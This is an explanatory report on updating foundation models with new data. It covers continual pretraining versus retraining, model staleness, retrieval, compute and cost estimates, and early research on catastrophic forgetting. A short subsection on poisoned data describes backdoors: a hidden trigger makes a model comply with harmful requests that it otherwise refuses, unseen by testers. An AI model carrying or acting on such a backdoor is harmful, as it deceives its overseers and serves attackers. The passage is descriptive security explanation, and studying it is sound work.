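# Updating language and vision models on newly collected data: continual pretraining, its costs and its poisoning risks

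## What does it mean to update a trained model on new data?

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains on broad data, such as text and pictures from across the web, and then adapts to many uses. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on foundation models. Training one takes a lot of time and money, and the developer stops collecting data on a particular date, so the data does not cover later elections, software versions or scientific results. Every few months, the model's owner must therefore choose between training a replacement from scratch and training the existing model further on newer data. This further training is usually called continual pretraining when the update is large.

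### What training changes

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Before training, the weights are random and the output is noise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as adjusting the strengths of these connections whenever the model makes mistakes. A trained model's knowledge of a subject, such as Paris or Python, is spread across its weights.

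A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. As a rule of thumb, a token is about three quarters of an English word, but this depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a million tokens as roughly 555,000 words with the company's current tokenizer and about 750,000 with its older ones.

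Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The developer feeds the network a stretch of text, the network gives a probability to every token that might come next, and the training program checks which token did come next. The loss is the number that measures how badly the model predicted. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, write it, for a text of $T$ tokens, as

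$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $P$ is the probability that the model gave it after reading everything before it. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum. If it gave only 0.01, the token adds 4.6. An average loss of 2.3 means that the model is about as unsure as somebody choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

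After each batch of text, the program calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves it slightly that way. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Developers normally raise it quickly at the start of a run and then reduce it, so that the last steps are very small. Pretraining repeats this process for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The updates make the training text more probable without checking whether it is true or still current, so a forged page changes the weights in the same way as a good encyclopedia article.

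BERT and related models learn by filling in hidden tokens rather than by predicting the next one. *Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists many early studies of updating that used these models. Vision models use other losses. All of these models learn through the same loop of guess, loss and small correction.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as instructions paired with good answers, to shape particular skills or behaviour. Developers usually also train the model on preference data, in which people have marked the better of two answers.

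### Checkpoints and the knowledge cutoff

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Developers save many during a long run, and the last one is the finished model. Every update starts from a checkpoint, though not necessarily the last one. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024) cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which took a checkpoint saved before the learning rate had shrunk and trained it on another 6 trillion tokens. The resulting model was much better at writing code.

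A model's weights stop changing when training ends, and conversations with users normally don't alter them. The knowledge cutoff is the date at which the training data ends, and a model has information about later events only if someone provides it or the model looks it up. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cutoff of January 2026 for Claude Fable 5, which came out in June. Its successor, Fable 5.1, came out on 1 September with data up to June. Continuing to train an existing model and training a new one from scratch can produce the same cutoff, so an outsider can't tell from a later date which method the owner used.

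A model's cutoff date is imprecise. Anthropic distinguishes the end of the training data from a "reliable" cutoff, the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the training data ends in July 2025 and the reliable cutoff is February 2025. A plausible reason for the gap is that people keep writing about an event for years, so the most recent months are always the most thinly covered. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark that estimates cutoffs by testing models, reports that asking a model for its cutoff is little help, because some models give a date that is far too early and also invent events from well after their actual training period.

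### Four ways to give a model new information

One news event can illustrate all four. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended access to both because of US export controls. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. The training data for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ends in May 2026, so it includes none of this. Suppose Anthropic wants Opus 5 to answer questions about the suspension correctly.

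It could retrain from scratch by resetting every weight to a random value, adding the June and July news reports to all the old data, and running all of pretraining again, followed by fine-tuning. The model would learn about the suspension during pretraining, as it would about millions of other events. Retraining a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

With continual pretraining, the company would instead load an existing checkpoint, collect web pages from June and July, and resume next-token training on them. The kind of objective stays the same and only the data changes. Reports of the suspension would be scattered through the new pages, and training would adjust the weights until the model was likely to continue a sentence about Fable 5 with the true sequence of events. The model would also learn much else from those two months.

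Researchers use the term "continual pretraining" differently. Ibrahim and colleagues have in mind large updates, with at least 100 billion tokens in each phase. Shi and colleagues use a separate name, domain-adaptive pretraining, for cases such as a hospital further training another company's general model on unlabelled medical text. Because the procedure is the same, it is simplest to call both continual pretraining and keep track of how large each update is and where its data came from.

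Fine-tuning would be quicker and narrower. The company would write perhaps a few hundred questions about the suspension, with correct answers, and train the model on those pairs. The model might then correctly answer "When did Fable 5 come back?" but still be unable to answer questions about what else happened in June.

Anthropic left the weights unchanged and put the information in the system prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts* page describes this as a block of text that opens every conversation on its website and apps and supplies up-to-date information. Software blogger Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the passage on the suspension from Opus 5's prompt. The passage gives the dates and notes that the events fall after the training-data cutoff, so Claude "knows about them only from this notice". It also tells the model to search for anything newer when it can.

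Information of this kind exists only in the prompt. Anthropic notes that its prompt updates don't apply to the API that other companies use to access its models, so a developer who calls Opus 5 that way gets the same weights without the notice. The notices can also be temporary. In April 2026 Anthropic removed a clarification about Donald Trump's presidency from its prompt because the new model's training data already covered it. Daily.dev's summary of a post by Willison, *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, lists this change.

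Web search and external databases work on the same principle as the notice, but the model fetches the text when a question calls for it. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, count such outside memory as a form of continual learning in its own right and see the field moving toward it. In practice, owners combine methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists repeated fine-tuning and access to databases of recent facts as common ways to keep a released model current. Lookup suits a single fact that somebody knows to look for. It is probably a poor substitute for training when a whole body of material is new, such as a language the model reads badly, because the model still has to understand what it retrieves.

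### Three kinds of newly collected data

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it receives later. Its size depends a good deal on the source of the new data.

A later crawl of the same sources is the mildest case, because most of the pages are in the same languages and on the same subjects as before. Ibrahim and colleagues class the latest web scrape as a weak shift, and they tested a weak shift with two general collections of English text. But newer text can contradict older text. Shi and colleagues give the example of the footballer Lionel Messi, who "plays for team Barcelona" in text from 2004 to 2021 and for Inter Miami in text from 2024. Even retraining on everything doesn't resolve the contradiction, because the data then contains both statements.

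A new domain or a new language is a much larger change, because both the vocabulary and the likely order of tokens are different. Ibrahim and colleagues used a move from English to German as the strong shift in their experiments. Going from chemistry papers to biology papers would be a domain change within one language. A method that handles a new domain well may do badly when data changes over time. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight update methods on both kinds of change and found that none handled every case well.

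The third source is records from the model's own users, such as conversations, ratings, corrections and bug reports. Anthropic (2026) lists, among the possible training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, user data from feedback or bug reports and data that users have explicitly permitted it to use. These records differ from a web crawl in who wrote them as well as in subject. Part of a conversation log is the model's own output, so training on it feeds the model some of its earlier answers. The rest comes from people who are using the model directly and may well know that it could learn from them.

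### How an update fails

Simply resuming training on new data often produces a far worse model than retraining on everything. Ibrahim and colleagues give two reasons, poor adaptation and catastrophic forgetting. Both can be described by comparing the loss of the weights before the update, $\theta_0$, with the loss of the weights after it, $\theta_1$, measured separately on held-out old text and held-out new text.

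Poor adaptation means that the model learns little from the update, so $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta_1)$ stays well above the loss that a model retrained on old and new data together would reach. The likely cause is a learning rate that is too low. Most training runs end with a very low learning rate, and if the update continues at that rate, the weights hardly change.

Catastrophic forgetting means that $\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(\theta_1) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(\theta_0)$ is large, which indicates that the model's earlier abilities have sharply declined. Researchers knew about this problem in neural networks long before large language models existed. It arises because training lowers the loss only on the current training text. If that text is all German, a step that improves the model's German can damage its English or arithmetic, and the training loss doesn't measure that damage.

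The two failures trade off against each other, since larger training steps help the model learn the new data but do more damage to what it learned from the old. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* found this trade-off when comparing methods. Prompt-based methods fitted new tasks quickly but overwrote earlier abilities. Distillation methods, which train a model to imitate another model's outputs, accumulated knowledge steadily but resisted new updates.

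The owner also wants the model to forget some things. Shi and colleagues describe three aims for updating a model over time: keep old knowledge that is still true, acquire new knowledge, and replace what is out of date. A model that has learned of Messi's move will predict a sports page from 2015 slightly worse than before. A rise in loss on old text can therefore reflect damage, correction, or both, and we can't tell which from the loss alone.

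### Poisoned data and backdoors

Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in training data to change what a model learns. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) lists public sources such as Wikipedia and the human preference data used in later training as possible targets. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as an odd string of characters. In the standard case in *PermaFrost-Attack* (2026), the model refuses a harmful request but complies when the trigger is present, so a tester who doesn't know the trigger sees only the refusal. The paper's experiments used fine-tuning as a stand-in for poisoned pretraining.

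## Why do owners update a model instead of retraining it from scratch?

Owners update a model because it goes stale, and they continue from the old weights because that is usually cheaper than starting again. The savings depend on how many updates they plan and how much old text they repeat in each one. They could also skip training and have the model retrieve current documents, which works better for some kinds of staleness than for others.

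### How models go stale

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, trained pairs of small language models on equal amounts of text. One model's data stopped in September 2017, and the other's ran through 2018 and 2019. They tested both on unseen news stories and scientific abstracts from 2018 and 2019, measuring perplexity, the exponential of the average loss (lower is better). The model with older data had 6% higher perplexity on one news collection, 8% higher on the abstracts and 16% higher on a larger news collection. The gap widened as the test text got newer.

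Performance declined fastest on names and numbers, and faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle. On words that had only recently become common, such as "Novichok", the model trained on old data had a perplexity of about 110, against 22 for all words. By the end of 2019, a model 60% larger but trained on old data did worse than the smaller one trained on fresh data.

More recently, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, pretrained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of web text in three large collections going back to 2013. They then tested every model on every year. If $L(s,t)$ is the loss on text from year $t$ of a model trained on year $s$, the cost of the mismatch is

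$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t)$$

This excess loss grew smoothly with the number of years between $s$ and $t$. It grew faster when the test text was newer than the training text, as it is for every deployed model. Some of the drift comes from changes in how the text was collected rather than in how people write. Common Crawl, the public web archive behind all three collections, widened its coverage in 2017, and the mix of topics changed sharply that year.

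Results for commercial models depend a lot on the test. Thomas and colleagues found that GPT-5.6's scores fell over time on predicting scientific citations but rose on questions about the news. However, the news questions end in 2020, so the rise is little evidence of how well the model knows events after its cutoff. *Test of Time* (2025) reports that eight frontier models showed no decline after their cutoffs on questions that a language model had written from research papers. Their scores did decline on fill-in-the-blank questions made from the same papers. A flat benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model is current.

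Law gives a cleaner test, because an amendment changes the right answer on a known date. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote 115 questions about German provisions that changed after November 2024. In one, a tenant objects by email to a termination notice. Email objections became valid in January 2025; before that, the law required a signed letter. Without outside help, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome 40% of the time. Many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, so guessing would have done about as well. The model's legal reasoning was never fully correct, and it never declined to answer, though it had that option.

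Software is a less clear case. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on three Python libraries. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on functions that had stayed the same. Closeness to the models' training cutoffs didn't explain the lower scores. Training combines many versions of a library in one set of weights, and the models often fail to identify which version applies. Adding the newest version in an update may not fix that.

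The same blending can make a model's knowledge older than its stated cutoff. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) tested models on monthly versions of 5,000 Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and defined a model's effective cutoff as the month whose versions it predicted best. RedPajama's training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, yet the 7-billion-parameter model best predicted versions from mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in that data came from versions before 2023, mostly copies in web crawls that the developers' duplicate filters had missed. Models trained on the Pile, which includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, did match the stated date.

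So it matters how much of the training text is recent, not just whether any is. *LLMLagBench* adds that one model can have several partial cutoffs, because different training phases add different knowledge. Continuing to train a model on new text alone probably moves its effective cutoff further forward than mixing the same text into a full retraining run, where old versions would outnumber it.

### What looking things up can fix

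An old model can do very well with retrieval, which fetches text from a search engine or database, if the right passage reaches the prompt. Lazaridou and colleagues tested a model trained on data through 2008 and another trained on data through 2009 with questions about 2009 news articles, and found no difference between them when both were given the relevant article.

On the German law questions, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the correct outcome 40% of the time without retrieval and 83% of the time with a system that searched a database of dated statutes and returned only the versions in force on the date in question. With ordinary web search, it reached 47% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached 63%. Even with the dated statutes, the models' legal reasoning was fully correct only about half the time. In *LibEvoBench*, including documentation in the prompt raised scores by 10 to 20 points, but naming the library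 version did not raise them.

*From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) points out that a model that decides when to search often fails to do so when its partial knowledge is enough to produce a confident wrong answer. In programming, for example, if an old function still runs in the new version, the code passes its checks and nothing prompts the model to open the documentation.

The documents can also be out of date. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official medical, legal, software or platform guidance had reversed. They gave models a superseded document on questions that the models had answered correctly without help. With no instruction to trust the document, one Llama model changed 30% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and one Qwen model changed 37%. Telling the models to follow the document raised the figures to 66%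 and 75%. The stronger GPT-5.5 also switched to the wrong answer on 74 of 83 medical questions. Models followed current documents 97% to 100% of the time, so the problem is that they follow outdated documents as well as current ones.

Dates on the documents helped only a little. If the prompt stated when the guidance had stopped applying, the larger models almost always switched to the right answer. But someone has to maintain that information, and most web pages don't include it.

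Questions that combine several facts are even harder. *RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) compared retrieval with fine-tuning on events from 2024 and 2025, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model whose knowledge ended in 2023. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | One recent fact | Several entities and dates | Facts from before 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 11 | 2 | 46 |
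| Fine-tuning | 71 | 10 | 35 |
| Basic retrieval | 80 | 17 | 11 |
| Retrieval arranged by time | 92 | 61 | 50 |

Basic retrieval was more accurate than fine-tuning on new facts but reduced accuracy on old ones far more. This is probably because the database held only recent facts, so a question about 2014 retrieved passages about the wrong years. The last row is Liu and colleagues' own system, which puts the retrieved events on a timeline and prompts the model to recall earlier history. Much of the weakness therefore comes from simple retrieval systems rather than retrieval itself.

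Training and retrieval also work together. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes an experiment that generated synthetic text from a small collection of documents and continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on it. Without access to the documents, the model's accuracy on questions about them rose from 39% to 56%. This increase was over 80% of the gain from retrieval, and the trained model did better still when it could also retrieve. Good retrieval can therefore reduce how often a model needs training, but it doesn't fully replace training.

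### Counting the computation

A common rule estimates the computation for a training run as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model, nearly all of them weights) and $D$ is the number of tokens that the model reads. To predict a token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out the corrections takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction, which brings the total to six operations. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, $N$ counts the ones in use.

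Suppose a firm has a 10-billion-parameter model, collects five batches of 300 billion tokens, and wants a current model after each batch. It can retrain from scratch on everything collected so far, or it can continue training the last model on only the new batch. It can also continue with replay, which means mixing old training text into the new so that the model forgets less. The last column assumes a generous amount of replay, with each update adding as many old tokens as new ones.

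| Round | Retrain on everything (billion tokens) | Update on new text only | Update with equal replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 600 | 300 | 600 |
| 3 | 900 | 300 | 600 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 300 | 600 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 300 | 600 |
| Total | 4,500 | 1,500 | 2,700 |

By the rule, retraining takes $6 \times 10^{10} \times 4.5 \times 10^{12} = 2.7 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Updating takes $9 \times 10^{22}$, a third as many. For $T$ equal batches of $b$ tokens, retraining reads $b + 2b + \dots + Tb = bT(T+1)/2$ tokens and updating reads $bT$, so the saving is

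$$\frac{bT(T+1)/2}{bT} = \frac{T+1}{2}$$

The saving grows with every round, because retraining rereads the first batch each time. Ten batches give a factor of 5.5.

Equal replay cuts the saving in the example from 3 times to about 1.7. The general formula becomes $T(T+1)/(4T-2)$, which is 1 for two batches, so a firm that plans a single update with equal replay, and has as much new text as old, saves no computation. With only 5% extra old text in each later round, the five-batch saving is still about 2.9 times. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided the extra computation by holding the total number of tokens fixed, so that each replayed token replaced a new one.

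These ratios assume that the updated model is about as good as the retrained one. Experiments that tested this assumption found savings of the same order, 2.6 times for text models and about 2.5 times for image-text models.

### What that means in money

The costs are small for the firm in the example. If a chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, retraining in all five rounds would take 187,500 chip-hours and cost $375,000. Updating would cost $125,000, or $225,000 with equal replay. A company might well pay an extra $250,000 to avoid the complications of updating.

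Leading models can cost tens of millions of dollars to train, although published estimates vary with what they count. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that GPT-4 cost about $40 million, counting energy and the depreciation of chips, servers and networking during the final training run. A chart on Voronoi, based on Stanford's 2024 AI Index, gives over $78 million for the same model at cloud rental prices. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Epoch AI expects rental prices to overstate the cost, because developers usually own their hardware or have private agreements. The higher figure may still be the better guide to some decisions, because chips retraining an old model can't earn money from other work.

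Neither figure includes staff costs. For four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, the paper also estimated the cost of the whole development process, including experiments. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of that cost, including their equity, while hardware accounted for 47% to 65% and energy for only 2% to 6%. An update that uses a tenth of the tokens cuts the computing cost of the final run by about nine tenths, but it doesn't cut salaries in proportion.

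Training costs have risen quickly since then, and Epoch AI now estimates that they grow by a factor of 3.5 each year. A chart on Dror Poleg's website, which uses Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, shows the most expensive run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. In 2024, Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and that still looks about right. These are outside estimates with wide margins of error. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, so outsiders often can't apply the $6ND$ rule.

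If a training run on 40 trillion tokens cost $400 million, an update on 4 trillion new tokens would cost $40 million at the same price per token, or $80 million if it also replayed an equal number of old tokens. Retraining the model from scratch on all 44 trillion would cost $440 million, enough for five updates with replay or eleven without.

### The owner's incentives

The owner can't recover the money spent on the first training run. Excluding that run from the example strengthens the case for updating, because the four later rounds use 1.2 trillion tokens if the firm updates the model and 4.2 trillion if it retrains, 3.5 times as many. But the old run becomes less valuable over time. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, so last year's checkpoint represents about a fifth of the computation used for this year's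 leading model, which is one reason to retrain from scratch.

Some firms never pay for a first training run because developers such as Meta and Google publish the weights of some models, and anybody with modest hardware can continue training them. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) used one machine with eight graphics processors to train six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on web pages from after each model's cutoff. A selection of 6 billion tokens worked about as well as a broader one of 40 billion. Even the broader selection is less than 1% of the 4.2 trillion tokens in the original training of OLMo 2, one of the six models.

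Five of the six models got better at answering questions about news from after their training cutoffs, and average scores on thirteen general tests barely moved. OLMo 2 7B gained 12 percentage points on true-or-false questions about recent news, while Llama 3.1 8B, which had originally been trained on far more text, gained 2. Without such updates, small firms and universities would often have no new model at all. Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues argue in *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* that high retraining costs also concentrate control of these systems in a few companies.

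Competition also pushes owners to release often. Ibrahim and colleagues expect organisations to update their models "to stay abreast of the competition" as better datasets appear. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 less than three months after Fable 5. A developer on that schedule has little time for a full pretraining run that takes months, although a company with enough chips can prepare one model while selling another.

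Finally, the old data may no longer be available. Licences can lapse, and storing huge collections costs money. Cheng and colleagues note that Common Crawl removed *New York Times* articles from recent releases over copyright concerns and stopped collecting them. A firm that builds on somebody else's open model usually never had the old data, because the developers of almost all such models keep it private. The firm therefore can't retrain on old and new data together, and it must find a substitute for the original text if it wants to use replay.

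### What an update does not save

The owner has to collect and filter the new text whether they update the model or retrain it from scratch. New crawls also include many pages from earlier ones. In the releases that Öncel and colleagues used, 60% to 70% of the web addresses had appeared in earlier crawls. Some of those pages had changed since, so the owner can't simply discard them.

Updating a model takes new test questions as well as new training text, because the owner has to evaluate it again. When Öncel and colleagues updated OLMo 2 7B, it went from wrong to right on 25% of the true-or-false questions about recent news, and from right to wrong on 13%. The overall score improved, but customers could still lose correct answers they relied on. Old test results also predict later scores poorly. Thomas and colleagues tried to predict the scores of 19 open models from earlier scores on 12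 dated collections of test questions. Using only the latest year's score cut the average error by about a third compared with averaging all past years. On a coding benchmark, the error in predicting next month's score more than doubled when the evidence was twelve months old instead of one.

An owner who updates the base model generally has to repeat post-training, which covers fine-tuning and preference training. Öncel and colleagues repeated it for two models, and the new knowledge survived instruction fine-tuning in both. Preference training then removed part of the gain in Llama 3.1 8B but increased it in OLMo 2 7B, so the owner can't assume that an improvement in the base model will reach users.

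Fixed costs like these reduce the relative saving from updating. Suppose evaluation and post-training together cost as much per release as training on one batch. In the five-batch example, updating without replay then costs 10 units instead of 5, and retraining costs 20 instead of 15. Retraining therefore costs twice as much as updating, instead of three times as much.

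## What had lifelong learning research found before large models?

Updating a model saves money only if the updated model keeps most of its old abilities. Researchers have studied how to preserve those abilities since the late 1980s, under the names lifelong learning and continual learning, mostly in networks far smaller than today's foundation models. They learned early why networks forget and developed several kinds of remedy, but companies mostly kept retraining their models from scratch.

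### Networks that forgot how to add

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one, such as 1 + 7 and 4 + 1. Once it answered all of them correctly, they trained it on the 17 sums that contain a two and kept testing it on the first set. French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that its accuracy on the first set fell to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by round 15.

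People forget old material more slowly than neural networks do when learning something new. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first list faded gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar exercise, it lost the first list almost at once, and they called this catastrophic forgetting. In *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, Ratcliff (1990) found the same rapid loss in other networks that studied items one after another. These networks also didn't get steadily better at distinguishing studied items from new ones as training went on.

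When a network learns a new task, the many small changes to its weights don't cancel out in their effect on old tasks, because the tasks share weights. Researchers expected some interference, but *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had suggested in 1986 that the changes would mostly cancel out. Suppose a network has learned 1 + 7 and is then trained on 2 + 7. Many weights contribute to each sum, which also lets the network handle inputs it has never seen. A correction that improves its answer to 2 + 7 therefore changes its answer to 1 + 7 as well, and nothing in the new training data undoes the damage.

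The same network can learn both tasks if the trainer mixes them, so a lack of capacity doesn't cause the forgetting. French's review describes a similar pattern in rats. Rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, and then after 8 seconds, got no benefit from their earlier training when the interval went back to 40. Rats that had learned both intervals together could switch quickly between them.

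Forgetting can also be less complete than test scores suggest. Some early networks failed every old question but relearned the old material very quickly, though later work found that networks don't always do this. Hou and colleagues cite a study of large language models in which part of the measured forgetting was likewise recoverable, because the model still had the knowledge but no longer applied it to the task.

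### Stability and plasticity

Researchers call a network stable if it keeps what it has learned and plastic if it readily learns new things. Freezing every weight makes a network perfectly stable but not at all plastic, while ordinary training on new data alone makes it very plastic but barely stable.

Lowering the learning rate is a poor compromise between keeping old skills and learning new ones. *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) fine-tuned a network to recognise bird species after it had learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.0% to 50.9%. Cutting the learning rate of the shared layers to a tenth raised this only to 52.2%, and it lowered accuracy on birds from 57.0% to 54.9%. A lower learning rate slows changes to every weight equally, including weights that the old task hardly uses.

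### Protecting important weights

Regularisation methods add a penalty to the loss to discourage changes that would harm old abilities. The best known is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) at the AI company DeepMind introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Training on task A produces the weights $\theta_A^*$. The network then trains on task B with the loss

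$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{A,i}^*)^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_B$ is the ordinary loss on task B, $F_i$ measures how much weight $i$ mattered for task A, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to protect the old task. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, and the more important weights have stiffer springs.

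Two weights are enough to show the effect. Suppose both equal 1 after the old task, with $F_1 = 10$ and $F_2 = 0.1$, and the new task needs them to add up to 4, so that $\mathcal{L}_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 4)^2$. Ordinary training moves both weights equally, to 2 and 2. With $\lambda = 1$, EWC instead minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 4)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[10(\theta_1 - 1)^2 + 0.1(\theta_2 - 1)^2\right]$$

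Setting both derivatives to zero gives

$$4 - \theta_1 - \theta_2 = 10(\theta_1 - 1) = 0.1(\theta_2 - 1)$$

so the unimportant weight moves 100 times as far as the important one. The table also includes a penalty that protects both weights equally, using the average of the two $F$ values. It estimates the rise in the old loss as $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i - 1)^2$, because $F_i$ approximates how sharply the old loss curves upward around its minimum.

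| Method | Final weights | Loss on new task | Rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.00 and 2.00 | 0.00 | 5.05 |
| Equal penalty | 1.28 and 1.28 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| EWC | 1.02 and 2.80 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. They created each new task by choosing one way to shuffle the pixels and applying it to every picture. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks, and with an equal penalty on all weights, it couldn't learn the next task properly. With EWC, it learned a long sequence of tasks with only a modest rise in errors. The researchers also trained networks to play ten Atari games. The maximum total score was 10, for reaching human level on every game. The total stayed below 1 with ordinary training, while networks with EWC learned to play several games.

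The importance values come from the Fisher information, a statistical measure of how sensitive the network's predictions are to each weight:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y|x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

For each old input $x$, the program calculates how much a small change in weight $i$ would change the log probability of each answer $y$ that the network could give. It then squares these values and averages the squares using the network's own probabilities for the answers. A weight that has no effect on the output gets a value of zero.

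*Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) points out that the computation needed for the exact version of elastic weight consolidation (EWC) grows in proportion to the number of possible outputs. This is manageable for recognizing ten digits, but a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would need 100,000 calculations for every position in the text, so anyone using EWC at that scale has to approximate.

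Approximating the Fisher information can make EWC look worse than it is. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares several ways to compute it on a set of photographs divided into five two-class tasks. Average accuracy was 69.5% without protection, 84.9% with exact values and 83.4% with a shortcut that popular software libraries use. Exact values computed from 500 old examples gave 84.6% and added less than a minute to a ten-minute training run. On MNIST, the shortcut needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact method, so a researcher who copied $\lambda$ from another paper could easily get poor results. Van de Ven concludes that many published EWC scores could probably be improved.

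### Matching the old model's outputs

Li and Hoiem protected what the network does rather than the values of its weights. Before training, their method runs every new image through the old network and records the probabilities it gives to the old classes. It then adds outputs for the new classes and trains only those at first. Finally, it trains all the weights to label the new images correctly while still reproducing the recorded probabilities. The loss for the old task is

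$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} = -\sum_i y'_i \log \hat{y}'_i, \qquad y'_i = \frac{y_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j y_j^{1/\tau}}$$

where $y_i$ is the old network's recorded probability for class $i$, and $\hat{y}'_i$ is the current network's probability after the same adjustment. With $\tau = 2$, which they used, recorded probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. This gives the small probabilities more influence, so the network also preserves which wrong answers it considers plausible.

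The method needs no old images, but it checks the old behaviour only on new images. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost on its original task. The bird network was first trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, and the other two on ImageNet.

| New task | Plain fine-tuning | Learning without forgetting | Old and new data together |
|---|---|---|---|
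| Indoor scenes | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Bird species | 8.4 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Handwritten digits | 10.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

The protection weakens as the new images become less like the old ones. A picture of a handwritten 4 reveals little about how the network tells dog breeds apart. Still, the method is useful for a firm that builds on somebody else's open model, because it requires only the old model. EWC also needs some of the old data, or a good substitute, to calculate the importance values.

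### Replaying old examples

Replay, which early researchers called rehearsal, repeats old training items while the network learns a new task. The training then also corrects errors on the old task, which makes it similar to training on both tasks mixed together, where forgetting did not occur. French's review reports that many ways of choosing which old items to repeat were tried, and all of them reduced forgetting.

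If the old data is gone, the old network can produce a substitute. In 1995 Anthony Robins fed random inputs into a trained network, recorded its outputs, and mixed these input-output pairs with the new examples. The pairs approximate what the network had learned, though real examples work better. Later versions use a generative model to produce realistic imitations of the old data. Other methods store real examples but use them differently. Gradient Episodic Memory, for instance, changes the direction of any training step that would increase the loss on the stored examples.

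Some of this work drew on neuroscience. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) proposed that the brain first stores a memory in the hippocampus, which later reinstates it so that the neocortex can absorb it slowly without losing the structure it has already learned.

### Separate weights for each task

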